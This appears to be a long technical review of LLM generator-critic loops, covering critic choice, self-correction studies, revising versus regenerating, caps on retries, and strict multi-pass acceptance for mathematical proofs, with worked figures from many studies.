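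Self-review rejected 41 of the 48 wrong drafts, the generator changed 32 of those, and 9 came out correct. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, the numbers were 27, 24 and 12. Self-review lost its lead at the last step, where 28% of the changes succeeded, compared with half for gpt-oss-20b. Tanveer concludes that the choice of critic affects which drafts get rejected much more clearly than how well the generator repairs them. That accurately describes which results reached statistical significance, but with so few changes the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in repair, and the paper's title is more definite than its data justify.

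One of the three damaged answers came from a geometry problem about counting circles. The generator had correctly answered 17. The self-review called the reasoning flawed and cited a theorem about triangles to argue for a smaller number. The generator then changed its answer to 7.

Such damage was rare only because the generator usually kept its answer after a false rejection. It changed its answer after 3 of the 18, each time for the worse. If it had changed its answer every time with the same result, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. Tanveer calls this "revision inertia", but the generator did not keep right and wrong answers equally often. After self-review it changed 78% of the wrong drafts and only 17% of the correct ones, so in effect it acted as a second check on the critic. One likely reason is that a model reworking a problem it can solve tends to reach the same answer again, whereas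 wrong answers are less stable. The experiment had no condition in which the generator tried again without a critique, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the content of the critiques.

Each additional correct answer took about 25,600 tokens with self-review and 23,700 with review by gpt-oss-20b. Review by Llama-3.1-8B doubled token use without changing any answers.

Tanveer recommends choosing a critic whose rejections are usually justified over one that catches the most errors. This suits a pipeline that sends the revision out unchecked, but it may not suit a loop that can discard drafts. Of the first drafts that self-review accepted, 34 of 41 (83%) were correct, compared with 51 of 72 (71%) for gpt-oss-20b. If those rates held on later attempts, a loop that keeps writing fresh drafts until one passes would end with a correct draft more often using self-review, though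 it would need more attempts.

This is a small study with one generator, one round of revision and one kind of problem. The critics differ in both family and ability, so the study cannot separate the benefit of an outside view from that of a better reviewer. To stay within a provider's rate limit, Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were still unreadable and counted as acceptances, which understates its catch rate. Llama-3.1-8B had returned mostly empty text when given the longer version, so its reviews may have been useless here partly because of the prompt.

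### Feedback that the generator ignores

In a larger experiment on the middle step, *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,181 competition problems through two designs, with the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the pipeline design, a planner broke each problem down, an executor wrote the answer, and a reviewer passed it or sent it back with comments. In the discussion design, three equal agents worked on a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

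The pipeline's reviewer was more reliable. When it raised a warning, the error was real 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the pipeline's next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion. Part of this gap arises because a single objection blocks a submission in the discussion, while the pipeline can go ahead with the answer it has. In one transcript, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one anyway. The discussion solved 89.2% of the problems and the pipeline 85.2%, though the discussion used about 50% more tokens.

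Ignored criticism also explained only part of the difference. When the first answer was wrong, the pipeline attempted a change in 51% of cases, and 21% of those attempts succeeded. The discussion attempted a change in 74% of cases, and 35% of those attempts succeeded. Because the pipeline's success rate was lower, attempting more changes would have closed only part of the gap.

One remedy is to add a rule to the prompt requiring the generator to acknowledge each criticism, but this lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%, and useful criticism changed the answer only 17.5% of the time. The generator could satisfy the rule by writing an acknowledgement and leaving the answer alone. Yang and colleagues then put the reviewer's comments directly into the executor's working context, which raised accuracy to 86.3%. They took this as a sign that more direct criticism gets more use. Useful criticism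 did change the answer more often than under the acknowledgement rule, but the rate was only 23%, lower than in the original pipeline, so greater uptake cannot explain why this version was more accurate than the original.

A generator that ignores good advice also ignores bad advice. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the discussion kept it 71% of the time. How strictly a generator should have to follow its critic therefore depends on how often the critic raises false alarms. Forcing compliance makes sense with a compiler, but it would have done serious damage with the self-review in Tanveer's experiment.

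### How often a changed answer is correct

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) looks only at answers that changed. It covers five models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, with either three copies of a model debating or a single model reviewing itself. In all 14 combinations analysed, most of the changed answers were wrong, from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions to 94% for a tiny Llama model on school word problems. In Tanveer's data, the equivalent share is 74% for self-review (26 of 35 changes) and 50% for gpt-oss-20b (12 of 24). The paper counts any change of answer as a "detection", so its figures exclude feedback that the generator ignored.

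Accuracy can rise even when most changes are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. It rises when more wrong answers are corrected than right answers are lost. Half of the changes prompted by gpt-oss-20b were wrong, and accuracy still rose by 12 points. This reasoning contradicts Nilayam and colleagues' prediction that extra agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy while most changes are wrong. In one of their own tests, copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Although 84% of the changed answers were wrong, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute much of that gain to majority voting among the copies.

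They also put damage at under 2% of all changes, which seems inconsistent with their other numbers. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.7% of them. About a third of the changes were correct, so it repaired roughly 7.4% of the questions. Accuracy still fell by two points, so about 9.4% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong. Damage would then make up more than 40% of the changes and account for the whole loss.

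Regeneration works better when the feedback contains new information. Running a program and seeing it fail gives the generator information it could not have worked out by rereading its own draft. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start, and tests it with a realistic address. The error message shows that the script reads the server's name and port as the name of the database, and the agent rewrites that part.

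To measure such checks, Luo and colleagues had language models find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They rebuilt the computer's state at that point and scored it with the benchmark's official tests. Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14 points for every agent. But the agents' own checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those, so they caught and fixed only about 30% of wrong solutions. When the checks reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed them were correct.

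Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76% across the ten agents and had a 0.98 correlation with final accuracy. Some correlation is expected, because successful repairs count toward final accuracy. Models seem able to learn repair. Luo and colleagues let small models write a solution, had a stronger model check and fix it, and trained the small models on the stronger model's part. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. It also scored 4 to 9 points higher than training on runs the stronger model had done from start to finish, presumably because the small models got practice on the kinds of mistakes they make.

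Even exact feedback from a reliable checker often fails to produce a correction. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tool-calling tasks, each with about seven kinds of rule, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required reply format. A program checked every step and described any violation in detail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 65% of its violations. No other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

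Writing a good first draft and using feedback turned out to be different skills. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.2 completed 18% of the tasks without breaking a rule, and 25% when violations it later corrected were allowed. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 15% and 34%. A team choosing a generator on single-attempt scores would have picked GPT-5.2, which gains less from a loop. Ye and colleagues also saw models change correct tool settings while fixing wrong ones, and some models produced longer justifications for a mistaken approach when they had more room to reason.

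### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a model can improve its answer without outside information. Self-Refine reported large gains from a model's comments on its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its answer using only its own abilities. On reasoning tasks, the models struggled to improve, and their performance sometimes got worse.

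Part of the disagreement was about experimental design. Some of the gains in earlier papers depended on "oracle labels", meaning the experiment used the correct answers to guide the revision. If only wrong drafts go back to the generator, t is 1, the damage term in the formula above is zero, and revision can only help. Pipelines in real use don't have such labels, because a pipeline that already had the correct answers would not need the generator.

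In reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claimed the opposite in its title, and other researchers found gains under particular conditions, for instance when the method took the model's confidence into account. By 2026, researchers were mostly debating where self-correction works rather than whether it does. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games. With all models pooled, self-correction improved results on every benchmark, but by very different amounts.

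The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, and across all five models self-correction damaged at most 2.1% of the answers. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 12.75% of the answers but damaged 13.25%, so its score fell by half a percentage point.

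These percentages are shares of all questions, so they understate the damage for a model that starts with few correct answers. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5%. It repaired its answers to 11% of the questions and damaged 8.5%, losing more than three quarters of the answers it had originally got right, which looks more like guessing twice than correcting. The stronger Gemini Pro, which began at 34%, lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the same test and gained roughly one point overall.

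Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the subtasks of BBEH for how easily an answer can be verified. Self-correction tended to help more on subtasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This fits the view that the critic's judgement is the bottleneck, which is close to what Huang and colleagues had argued earlier. The correlation does not show whether self-correction improves results more than using the same computation to generate additional fresh answers.

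Another explanation for failed self-correction is that the model could fix the error but doesn't. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the rate for errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

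The blind spot seems to come largely from training. The usual collections of example answers contain polished text with hardly any "wait" or "however", so they rarely show anyone noticing a mistake halfway through. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Models trained to reason at length, whose training data contains many such corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. When models were shown mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to fix. A loop with a separate review call avoids much of the problem because the draft arrives as input, not as the model's own unfinished reply. The self-review in Tanveer's experiment worked this way and rejected 85% of the wrong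 answers, but it also rejected many of the right ones.

### Revising the draft or starting again

Revising a rejected draft keeps whatever was good in it, along with any misunderstanding that caused the error, while starting over discards both. If a contract summary is correct except for the notice period, and the comment identifies that error precisely, revision is clearly better because a complete rewrite could get the price wrong. If the generator summarised the wrong contract, starting over is better because nothing in the draft is worth keeping.

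Whether to revise a rejected draft or generate a fresh one depends on how often revision repairs wrong drafts. In the previous section's worked example, p was 0.4, t was 0.9 and f was 0.2, so a fresh draft is correct 40% of the time and about 8% of rejected drafts were actually correct. If revision preserves 83% of those correct drafts, as it did after self-review in Tanveer's experiment, it has to repair about 36% of the wrong ones to match a fresh draft. The generator repaired 44% of the wrong drafts returned to it with gpt-oss-20b as critic, and 22% with self-review. At those rates, revising is better with gpt-oss-20b as critic, and starting again is better with self-review.

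That calculation overstates how often a fresh draft succeeds, because rejected items tend to be the hard ones. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a single agent solved 57% of the problems on its first submission but only 37% of the remainder on its second, even with a record of its failed attempt and feedback from the evaluator. If a fresh draft succeeds on only 20% of rejected items, revision does better once it repairs about 15% of the wrong drafts, and it would then be the better choice with either critic. A team can find out which works better in its own pipeline by trying both on a sample of rejected items.

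Anchoring happens when an earlier draft makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistake in the next one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports a possible case from tests of three older models on school mathematics. Each model tried to correct its wrong solutions with and without its own hint about where the error was. The hint cut the success rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. The hints may have kept the models on a faulty line of reasoning, or they may just have pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek's successful corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with the hint, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

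Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors when asked whether the solution was correct, but it corrected 29% of them when asked to check and fix it. Evidently, a model can fix a mistake it has not identified if it works through the problem again. This is some reason to think that some apparently successful revisions are really second attempts at the task. Li gave the models only wrong solutions to correct, so the experiment does not measure how often they would make a correct solution wrong.

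The success of a revision can depend heavily on where the prompt directs the model's attention. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani et al., 2026) compares Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own output, with Self-Thought, in which the model first restates the task as a template listing the variables, constraints and problem type, then uses the template to solve it. The table shows results after one revision on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Brackets show the percentages of all puzzles repaired and damaged.

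| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8% | 25.5% (11.2 / 24.5) | 87.8% (51.0 / 2.0) |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33.7% (27.6 / 11.2) | 37.8% (30.6 / 10.2) |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 86.7% (11.2 / 11.2) | 88.8% (11.2 / 9.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 52.0% (5.1 / 37.8) | 85.7% (12.2 / 11.2) |

DeepSeek-R1 lost almost half of the puzzles it had solved when it criticised its answer (Self-Refine), but its score stayed about the same when it restated the task (Self-Thought). Averaged over five tasks, Self-Thought improved all four models by between 3 and 24 points, while Self-Refine made three of them worse. The models could see their old answers under both methods, so a revision can succeed with the old answer in view. But Self-Thought's template may also help for reasons unrelated to anchoring, since a good description of this type of puzzle is almost a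 method for solving it. Rahmani and colleagues did not set out to compare revisions with fresh drafts, and their results do not show what would happen if the old answer were removed.

Anchoring seems most likely when the generator has misunderstood the task, because criticism of individual steps doesn't correct that misunderstanding. Li suggests that strong models are more prone to anchoring, since their remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty logic, while weaker models make arithmetic errors. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models classified their own mistakes. A more practical sign of anchoring is a revision that repeats an error the critic has clearly described. Another revision is then unlikely to help, but a fresh draft might take a different approach.

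## Why the number of regenerations is capped

Developers usually stop a loop after a few regenerations, even if the critic hasn't accepted a draft, because each round adds expense and delay and tends to help less than the one before. Some items can't be solved as specified, and some loops would never end without a cap. Drafts accepted late are also less trustworthy than those accepted early. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes retry loops that fail by running out of attempts from those that fail by accepting a wrong draft. A higher cap helps only when the loop runs out of attempts.

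### Rounds cost money and time

Each round requires one call to the generator and at least one to the critic. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra solve chains of arithmetic steps and found that a yes-or-no check cost 0.874 times as much as solving a step. In the worked example for the success formula, the critic accepts 48% of drafts, so a loop without a cap needs an average of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, attempts. With one check per attempt at that relative cost, each accepted draft costs about as much as 3.9 generator calls.

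A cap of three attempts lowers the average only from 2.1 attempts per item to 1.8, because most items leave the loop early anyway. Cost is a much stronger reason for a cap when some items would otherwise go through dozens of rounds, or when a single round is expensive.

Coding agents at the payments company Stripe change a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. Stripe's *Minions* describes two levels of checking. A local check for style errors takes less than five seconds, so the agent repeats it until the code is clean. The agent then uploads its change, and Stripe's servers run the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. This step takes far more resources, so it runs at most twice. If tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one chance to repair the code and upload it again. After the second test run, the change goes back to the engineer who requested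 it.

Zhao and colleagues derive how often to run an expensive check on a long chain of steps, if a failed check means redoing everything since the last successful one. Frequent checks waste money on correct work, and rare ones let errors spoil more of it. If each step fails with probability ε and a check costs c times as much as a step, the best interval is

k* = ½ (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

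With the measured error rate of 4.9% and c = 0.874, the formula gives an interval of 3.8 steps between checks. In a test on 100 new chains of 16 steps, checking every fourth step used the fewest resources of any policy that met the reliability target, and one chain failed. The formula assumes that checks are never wrong, and a program did the checking in this test.

### Gains shrink

Kiecker and colleagues ran four published coding tools and a plain chat-style baseline with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. The share of completed tasks always rose steeply and then flattened. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, with almost no improvement after the fifth to seventh.

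The useful number of repairs varied more between tools than between models. With a tool that translates code, the first repair raised the completion rate by 32% relative to its previous level, and the second raised it by 1.5%. With the baseline, which wrote tests for Java programs, the rate more than tripled at the first repair, nearly doubled at the second and still rose by 13% at the fourth. A cap of two would suit the translation tool but would stop the baseline while repairs were still raising its completion rate.

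The gain from a repair round also depends on what the first prompt left out. Kiecker and colleagues ran two versions of a tool called OpenCodeInterpreter, one with the tests in the first prompt and one without. The first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6% in the version with the tests and almost tenfold in the version without them, because there the repair round gave the model its first information about what the tests required. A large gain from the first repair can therefore indicate a poor first prompt.

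Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four revisions on the short programming problems of HumanEval and MBPP. The first two revisions brought between 76% and 95% of the improvement that all four did. That alone doesn't show that later revisions are less effective, because fewer problems are left for them to solve. Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval counts for the seven models gives the success rate among the problems still open:

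| Revision | Problems still unsolved | Solved by this revision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

So the success rate falls as well as the number of problems. The true decline may be steeper, because Arimbur used HumanEval's tests as both critic and final judge, and those tests accept some wrong programs.

Better feedback can sometimes replace extra rounds. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the error before fixing it, the model solved 96.3% of HumanEval after two revisions, compared with 93.3% after four when it saw only the error message. Its first drafts were also about one point better in the run with the reasoning prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain the whole difference.

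Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to turn the decline into a formula for choosing a cap. They model the effectiveness of debugging attempt t as

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems that the first draft solves and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

t_θ = ln(100/(100 − θ)) / λ

attempts, which they round up to a whole number. For an 80% loss, this gives two attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33) and four for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). They conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

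The curve fitted well for 13 of the 18 models Adnan and Kuhn tested on HumanEval and poorly for three, including GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, which left too few points to fit. A close fit is fairly easy to get here, because each curve is fitted to at most six points, which mostly fall. The paper also gives two different values of λ for some models, such as 0.33 in the text and 0.47 in the table for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Adnan and Kuhn warn that the values depend on the set of problems, so a team would have to fit the curve to its own items. To do that, it would have to measure the gain at each round, which would leave little need for the formula.

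### Some items have no solution as specified

Some tasks can't be done correctly however many times a model revises its work, such as summarizing a contract clause that doesn't exist. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give this kind of reason for the cap in *CUA-GYM*, a pipeline that builds training tasks for agents that operate computers. For each task, one model prepares one computer in the starting state and another computer in the finished state, and a second model writes a program to score the result. The program must give the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. If it doesn't, or if another automatic check fails, the models revise their work, for at most five rounds. Wang and colleagues decided against more rounds because the tasks that fail all five mostly have ambiguous instructions or impossible requirements. They publish no counts to support this.

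Simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Suppose that 10% of items are impossible and the critic always rejects them, but it accepts 48% of drafts for the rest. Impossible items then make up 44% of the items left after three attempts and 75% after five, so each further rejection makes it more likely that the item itself is the problem.

Real critics, however, sometimes accept a draft for an impossible item. If a critic accepts 20% of wrong drafts, it will accept one for an impossible item within five attempts 67% of the time. Some bad tasks got through the loop of Wang and colleagues, which accepted about 36,500 tasks. A vote among language models later removed about 3,100 of them, and trial runs removed another 1,278 that a strong model either couldn't solve or solved too easily.

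A problem that one model repeatedly fails to solve may be easy for another. Arimbur lists HumanEval problems that none of the seven models solved in five attempts, yet Adnan and Kuhn report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all 164 problems in the benchmark. Reaching the cap is a good reason to stop asking the same model, but it does not show that the task is impossible.

### Later acceptances are less trustworthy

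A critic can become less trustworthy from one attempt to the next without changing at all. Suppose that half the items are easy, with a 0.7 chance that any draft is correct, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. The critic accepts correct drafts at t = 0.9 and wrong ones at f = 0.2 for both groups, and attempts are independent. For 10,000 items, the expected results are:

| Attempt | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Precision of this attempt | Still unaccepted | Hard items among them |
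|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 75% | 52% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,305 | 750 | 64% | 31% | 85% |
| 3 | 543 | 508 | 52% | 21% | 93% |
| 4 | 269 | 359 | 43% | 15% | 97% |

On the first attempt, the critic accepts 69% of the easy drafts (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) but only 27% of the hard ones (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), leaving 1,550 easy items and 3,650 hard ones for the second attempt. Of the accepted drafts, 91% of the easy ones are correct but only 33% of the hard ones, so precision drops towards 33% as the easy items leave the loop.

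The average chance of a correct draft is 0.4, as in the earlier worked example, where every item was equally difficult and precision was 75% at every attempt. When difficulty varies, precision starts at 75% but falls after the first attempt, and unlimited attempts would deliver 62% correct and 38% wrong outputs. A team that measures its critic only on first drafts would overestimate the share of delivered outputs that are correct.

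The best cap now depends on how much harm a wrong delivery does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt still gains slightly (543 against 508) and the fourth loses, so the team should allow three attempts. If a wrong delivery does twice that harm, one attempt is best. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that a low number of attempts was best in their experiment, which they attribute to later attempts going to hard items. In their data, weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, largely because of a subset of tasks with poor tests.

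Error rates vary between items in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's rate of wrong answers differed sharply between states of the same kind of arithmetic chain, and a single average rate did not describe the data.

The decline is much smaller with a strict critic. With f = 0.02, precision in the example falls only from 97% on the first attempt to 88% on the fourth, which is why proof systems with a near-perfect checker can run for many rounds. Useful feedback can also offset the decline. For items that reach the second attempt, a fresh draft has an average 28% chance of being correct. Comments that raised this to 40% would keep precision at 75%, but they would have to work on the hard items, which make up most of the group.

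### A loop may never settle

Kiecker and colleagues note that developers set limits partly to prevent endless cycles, in which one repair introduces the next fault. Lin and colleagues similarly say the cap in SciDER is meant to avoid stalls from "pathological reject cycles".

In one case of this kind from Arimbur's transcripts, Llama 4 Maverick's five programs for a single problem failed with a wrong result, an undefined name, two more wrong results and a timeout. An exact cycle is also possible in this design, because each new program depends only on the problem, the previous program and its error message, and the models ran with random variation switched off. If a model ever repeated an earlier program, the same sequence would follow, apart from small inconsistencies in the model service.

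Comparing each draft with the earlier ones would catch an exact cycle without a cap. Repeated error types are a less reliable sign that the loop is stuck. On one problem, Llama 4 Scout produced a type error, a wrong result and another type error, then solved it on the fourth attempt. On another, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong results in a row before solving it.

The risk of endless loops justifies capping regenerations, but it hardly helps in choosing the number, because a cap of twenty prevents an endless loop as surely as a cap of two.

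### Caps in working systems

Published systems count their limits in different ways and rarely explain the exact number. Stripe allows two test runs, so there can be one regeneration after the first upload. CUA-Gym allows five rounds, or four regenerations, and SciDER allows two regenerations for each agent. *SAFEdit* (2026), which edits code on instruction, allows three rounds of refinement and cites earlier research in which further rounds cost more, brought smaller gains and sometimes made the code worse.

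| System | Limit | Reason given | Measurements behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minions (Stripe) | 2 test runs | Tokens, computation, time; diminishing returns | None published |
| CUA-Gym (Wang and colleagues) | 5 rounds | Later failures mostly ambiguous or impossible tasks | An observation without counts |
| SciDER (Lin and colleagues) | 2 retries | Endless rejection | None; the ablations test other parts |
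| *SAFEdit* | 3 refinements | Accuracy against computing cost | Other researchers' results |

None of the four limits is based on a published comparison of different caps in the same system. Stripe's engineers write only that "we think there are diminishing marginal returns" and that their policy strikes a good balance.

The numbers are still reasonable by the existing measurements. In Arimbur's HumanEval data, one revision achieved 66% of the repairs that four did, and two achieved 83%. Stripe's agents also fix what they can locally before each upload, so they do more repair than the single regeneration after the tests suggests. But HumanEval's short, self-contained functions are a poor model of changes to a large payments system. Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes a week, so it could soon compare the changes that passed on the first test run with those that passed on the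 second, including how often engineers later had to correct them.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

A loop can decide after each check whether another revision is worthwhile. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule based on three quantities: the probability b that the current draft is correct, the probability r that a revision repairs a wrong draft, and the probability d that it damages a correct one. One more revision changes the expected share of correct drafts by

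(1 − b)r − bd,

so the loop should stop once b reaches r/(r + d).

To estimate b, they ask the critic about the same draft M times, with M = 8 in their tests. If the draft had probability p of being correct beforehand and S of the M verdicts are acceptances, Bayes' rule gives

b = p tˢ(1 − t)^(M−S) / [p tˢ(1 − t)^(M−S) + (1 − p) fˢ(1 − f)^(M−S)].

Suppose that a draft has a 40% chance of being correct (p = 0.4), that the critic accepts 90% of correct drafts (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), and that revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts and damages 20% of correct ones. The loop should then stop when b, the probability that the draft is correct given the critic's verdicts, reaches 0.6. With five acceptances out of eight, b is 0.71 and the draft goes out, but with four, b is 0.06 and the generator revises it. This calculation treats the eight verdicts as independent, so it overstates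 the certainty if the critic keeps making the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics with a small Qwen model, including a stress setting in which a deliberately mismatched prompt made revisions harmful. In that setting, five rounds of revision cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%, while the rule reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 revisions per problem. The gap is this large because the five-round policy revised every answer five times, even those the critic had accepted. A loop that stopped when most of the eight verdicts were acceptances reached 69.0%, so the rule's advantage over an ordinary loop was about three points. Its advantage over no revision could be chance.

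With a suitable prompt, five forced revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, and the adaptive rule reached 84.5%. No single number of rounds would have been right in both settings. The adaptive rule needs up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after revision, and eight critic calls per round, which is a lot for a small pipeline.

The rule can also fail badly when the critic barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With a Llama critic whose t exceeded its f by only 0.03, revision lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the best draft so far and replacing it only if a new one receives at least five more acceptances out of eight. That held accuracy at 79.3%. This method mostly prevents harm, and it gave up some of the gain where revision worked.

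A pipeline can also keep the limit on attempts but use some of them to start over with a fresh draft. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts per problem and cleared the conversation at a point chosen with their decay formula. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. Seven of the nine models improved at both restart points tested. The other two each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart but improved with the later one. Adnan and Kuhn did not compare these restarts with ones at arbitrary times, so the results support restarting more than they support the formula's timing.

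Arimbur compared four revisions with five fresh drafts for four models. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh drafts (79.9% against 76.8%), two stronger models did better with revision, and one did equally well with both. Both experiments therefore suggest that the small Llama model should start again sooner. Arimbur also found that revision used fewer tokens, but the fresh-draft total counts five drafts for every problem, even those where a loop would have stopped because the first draft was correct.

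A team can also limit the total number of attempts across all items instead of the number per item. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares two ways to allocate a fixed total, which are staying with each question until an answer passes and moving on to other questions, a policy called Reset and Discard. With 15,000 attempts for the 10,000 items in the mixed example, staying with each item would finish about 5,800 of them and deliver 3,630 correct results. Giving every item one attempt before giving any a second would deliver about 4,850 correct results and fewer wrong ones. The paper also reports that false acceptances can increase the number of correct answers when the policy is to stay with each question, because they end work on hard questions sooner.

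If a pipeline can recognise difficulty in advance, it can give each item its own limit. With an imperfect critic, it can be better to allow hard items fewer rounds than easy ones, although the opposite seems natural. In the mixed example, suppose a wrong delivery does as much harm as a correct one does good. Each attempt at a hard item then loses value on average, because it has an 18% chance of producing a wrong draft that the critic accepts and only a 9% chance of producing a correct one that it accepts. Running easy items until they pass and keeping hard ones out of the loop would deliver 46% of all items correctly and 4% wrongly. Allowing three attempts for every item would deliver 54% correctly and 25% wrongly.

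Difficulty is seldom so clear beforehand, but the reason for the first rejection is often a clue. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name and about 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. A pipeline could allow more revisions after an undefined name, and switch sooner to a fresh draft, another model or a person after a wrong result.

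## Many rounds and strict acceptance in mathematical proof

The low caps in the previous section come mostly from systems that write code or build tasks for other models. Systems that write mathematical proofs often run for dozens of rounds. A model may write a complete proof of a hard problem only once in many attempts, so a low cap would end most runs without a proof. An important proof can also justify many failed drafts. But each extra draft gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong proof, so designers combine high caps with a strict standard for acceptance. Most of these systems write their proofs in ordinary language and use a language model as the critic.

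### Requiring several passes

The simplest way to make such a critic stricter is to run it several times on the same draft and accept the draft only if every run accepts it. If one run accepts a correct draft with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the runs are independent, all m runs accept a correct draft with probability tᵐ and a wrong one with probability fᵐ. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, going from one run to five cuts the false acceptance rate from 20% to 0.03% but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 41%.

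The table applies this to a generator that is right only 5% of the time. The last column drops the assumption of independence and instead assumes that one wrong draft in ten contains an error the critic never detects. Each run accepts any other wrong draft with probability 1/9, so a single run still accepts 20% of all wrong drafts.

| Passes required | Correct drafts accepted | Drafts per acceptance (independent errors) | Precision (independent errors) | Precision (some errors never noticed) |
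|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 81% | 13 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 23 | 83% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 34 | 99% | 24% |

If the critic's errors are independent, requiring five passes instead of one raises precision from 19% to 99%, but the generator must write about eight times as many drafts for each acceptance. The extra checking takes little compute because it can stop at the first rejection. A wrong draft takes 1.25 critic calls on average, and a correct one takes about four.

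If the critic consistently misses one kind of error, a second pass helps a little, but further passes lower precision because they keep rejecting correct drafts while accepting drafts with the missed error every time. Different language models often accept the same wrong answers, so repeated calls to a single model are unlikely to be fully independent.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In their most effective variant, the critic reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, this lowered GPT-5-mini's false-accept rate from about 0.34 to 0.18 and its true-accept rate from 0.92 to 0.85. At these rates, if a generator is right 5% of the time, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would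 rise from 12% to 20%.

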